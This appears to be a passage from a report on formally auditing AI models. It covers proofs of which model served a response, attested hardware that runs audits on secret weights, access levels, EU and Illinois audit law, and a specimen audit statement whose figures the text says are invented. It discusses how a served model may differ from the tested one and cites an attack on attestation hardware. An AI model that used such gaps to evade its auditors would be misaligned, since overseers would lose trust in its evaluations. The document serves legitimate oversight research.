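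Others are trying to remove these restrictions. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims proofs for unmodified serving software with random sampling and hidden system prompts. Its main demonstration took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and part of the argument that the proofs are zero-knowledge is unfinished. The paper is the work of one independent researcher, so its claims need outside confirmation. *NanoZK* (2026) instead proves each layer separately, so many machines can share the work, and reports proofs of about 7 KB per layer for small networks.

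These proofs show which model produced a response. They put no bound on harm, since a harmful response can have a valid proof. In an audit, they are useful for connecting test results to the live service. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this as a practical use, in which an auditor could find out whether the running model is the one that third parties evaluated or a modified version to which their results no longer apply.

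### Running the audit inside attested hardware

A trusted execution environment can keep weights private with less computation. It is an isolated part of a processor that protects the data inside it and signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program it is running. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses such hardware to run safety benchmarks. The developer supplies the weights and the auditor supplies the tests, and neither has to show theirs to the other.

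The same arrangement could run a full search of the generation tree, which normally requires access to the weights. A company with secret weights could load them into the protected environment, let the auditor's program search the tree and publish the signed bounds. The auditor would get the results without receiving the weights.

The result is only as reliable as the hardware and the program. *Attestable Audits* acknowledges that its method depends on hardware makers and cites BadRAM, an attack on the memory of trusted execution environments. An attestation doesn't show that the program is correct, so someone has to read the search code. If the live service runs elsewhere, the signed result describes the tested file, which may not be the one being served.

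*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses the hardware to check the service itself. The provider records the state of the computation at the boundaries between blocks, and the client recomputes selected blocks in the protected environment. Results that differ only by small rounding errors count as a match. This tolerance makes the method practical across different machines, but a match doesn't establish the exact probabilities that a very tight bound might depend on.

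### What each level of access permits

Many outside auditors can only send queries and read the answers. Casper et al. (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that a rigorous audit needs more access. With the weights and activations, an auditor can run stronger attacks, study the model's internal workings and retrain it. Documentation, code and the developer's own test results help the auditor decide what to test. They also ask auditors to state what access they had, because readers can't interpret the results without knowing it.

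For formal claims, the difference is easy to specify.

| Access | Evidence that harm is possible | Evidence that harm is rare or impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | A harmful response, and a confidence bound on how often harm occurs | A confidence bound, never a proof of impossibility |
| Text and next-token probabilities | The exact probability of a witness, and a sound lower bound from several | A sound upper bound for one prompt, if the auditor can choose the opening of the response |
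| Weights and serving code | The same, plus importance sampling and searches that use activations | The same, plus proofs about software that applies to every prompt |

The middle row assumes that the service returns accurate probabilities for enough tokens. If it returned only the 20 most probable tokens, a search could still give valid bounds by treating the remaining probability as unresolved, but the bounds would often be wide. If the service did not let auditors choose the opening that the model continues, they could not search systematically. Wadhwa and colleagues regard their method as unsuitable for models behind an API, the interface through which outside software sends requests.

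An auditor who has a model's weights still needs to query the deployed service. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least query access, because it gives concrete evidence about the system. An auditor with only the weights can prove a great deal about them, but can't see any filter, hidden system prompt or later update in the service. The most convincing audit would combine a search on the weights with sampled responses from the live service.

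### What the law requires

The European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models since August 2026. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the Commission to check whether a provider is meeting its obligations when documents alone are insufficient, and to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that providers that refuse access face fines.

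The Commission could use these powers to request any level of access in the access table. An API that returns only text would limit the experts to confidence bounds. According to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, draft procedural rules also listed model weights and hosting infrastructure. Access to both would let experts repeat a search and compare the analysed file with the running one.

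The US state of Illinois has passed SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The text from the Illinois General Assembly defines these as developers whose annual revenues, including those of their affiliates, exceed $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The law also sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. California and New York don't require independent audits.

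The Illinois audits examine whether the developer complies with its duties. The developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it must also summarise its risk assessments before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. An auditor might therefore confirm that a developer carried out every promised test without confirming any particular probability of harm.

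In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, voluntarily committed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to admit embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators inside a company could in principle check the weights, the serving code and the live service together.

Article 92's list of powers, the duties in these summaries of the Illinois law, and the two companies' reported pledges don't include a formal bound on harmful outputs, but they don't prevent one either. A developer could put a numerical limit and the method of proof into its Illinois framework, which would give the annual auditor something definite to check. Such a promise would be premature for most broad risks because nobody can define the harm precisely enough, but it would be reasonable to ask for one now that covers a fixed list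 of private addresses or forbidden database commands.

### A specimen audit statement

The following statement covers toy prompt x1. It assumes the auditor had the weights, the serving code and ordinary access to the live service. The figures for rounding and the live test are invented.

| Condition | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim about the model | For prompt x1, the harm probability lies between 0.0488 and 0.0492. |
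| Claim about the live service | During the test period, the harm probability lay between 0.043 and 0.059, with 95% confidence. |
| Weights | Toy model, version 1. The auditor computed the file's hash and found the same hash on the serving machines. |
| Input | Exactly the tokens of x1, as the first message of a new conversation. No system prompt, no earlier messages and no prefilled answer. |
| Decoding rule | Temperature 1, without top-k or top-p truncation. The length limit allows all four responses to finish. |
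| Filters and tools | None. The software returns the first response it draws and doesn't store answers for reuse. |
| Harm oracle | A fixed table that labels the four complete responses. Both parties published its hash before the test, and two people confirmed every label. |
| Witnesses | "Comply, harm" with probability 0.030, and "Refuse, but, harm" with probability 0.019. |
| Remaining probability | The other two responses are harmless and have a total probability of 0.951. No unresolved mass remains. |
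| Rounding | The interval allows a relative error of 0.1% in each token probability. The largest difference between the auditor's machine and the serving machines was 0.02%. |
| Live test | The auditor fixed the sample size at 3,000 and sent x1 from ordinary accounts over seven days. The oracle labelled 151 responses harmful. The confidence interval assumes independent draws and an unchanged system. |
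| Not covered | Prompt x2, any rewording of x1, longer conversations, other decoding rules, and harm that arises from combining several responses. |
| Validity | The claim about the model holds for this file and these settings. The statement stops applying to the service when the weights, software, hardware type or any setting changes, and the auditor must repeat the live test after 90 days. |
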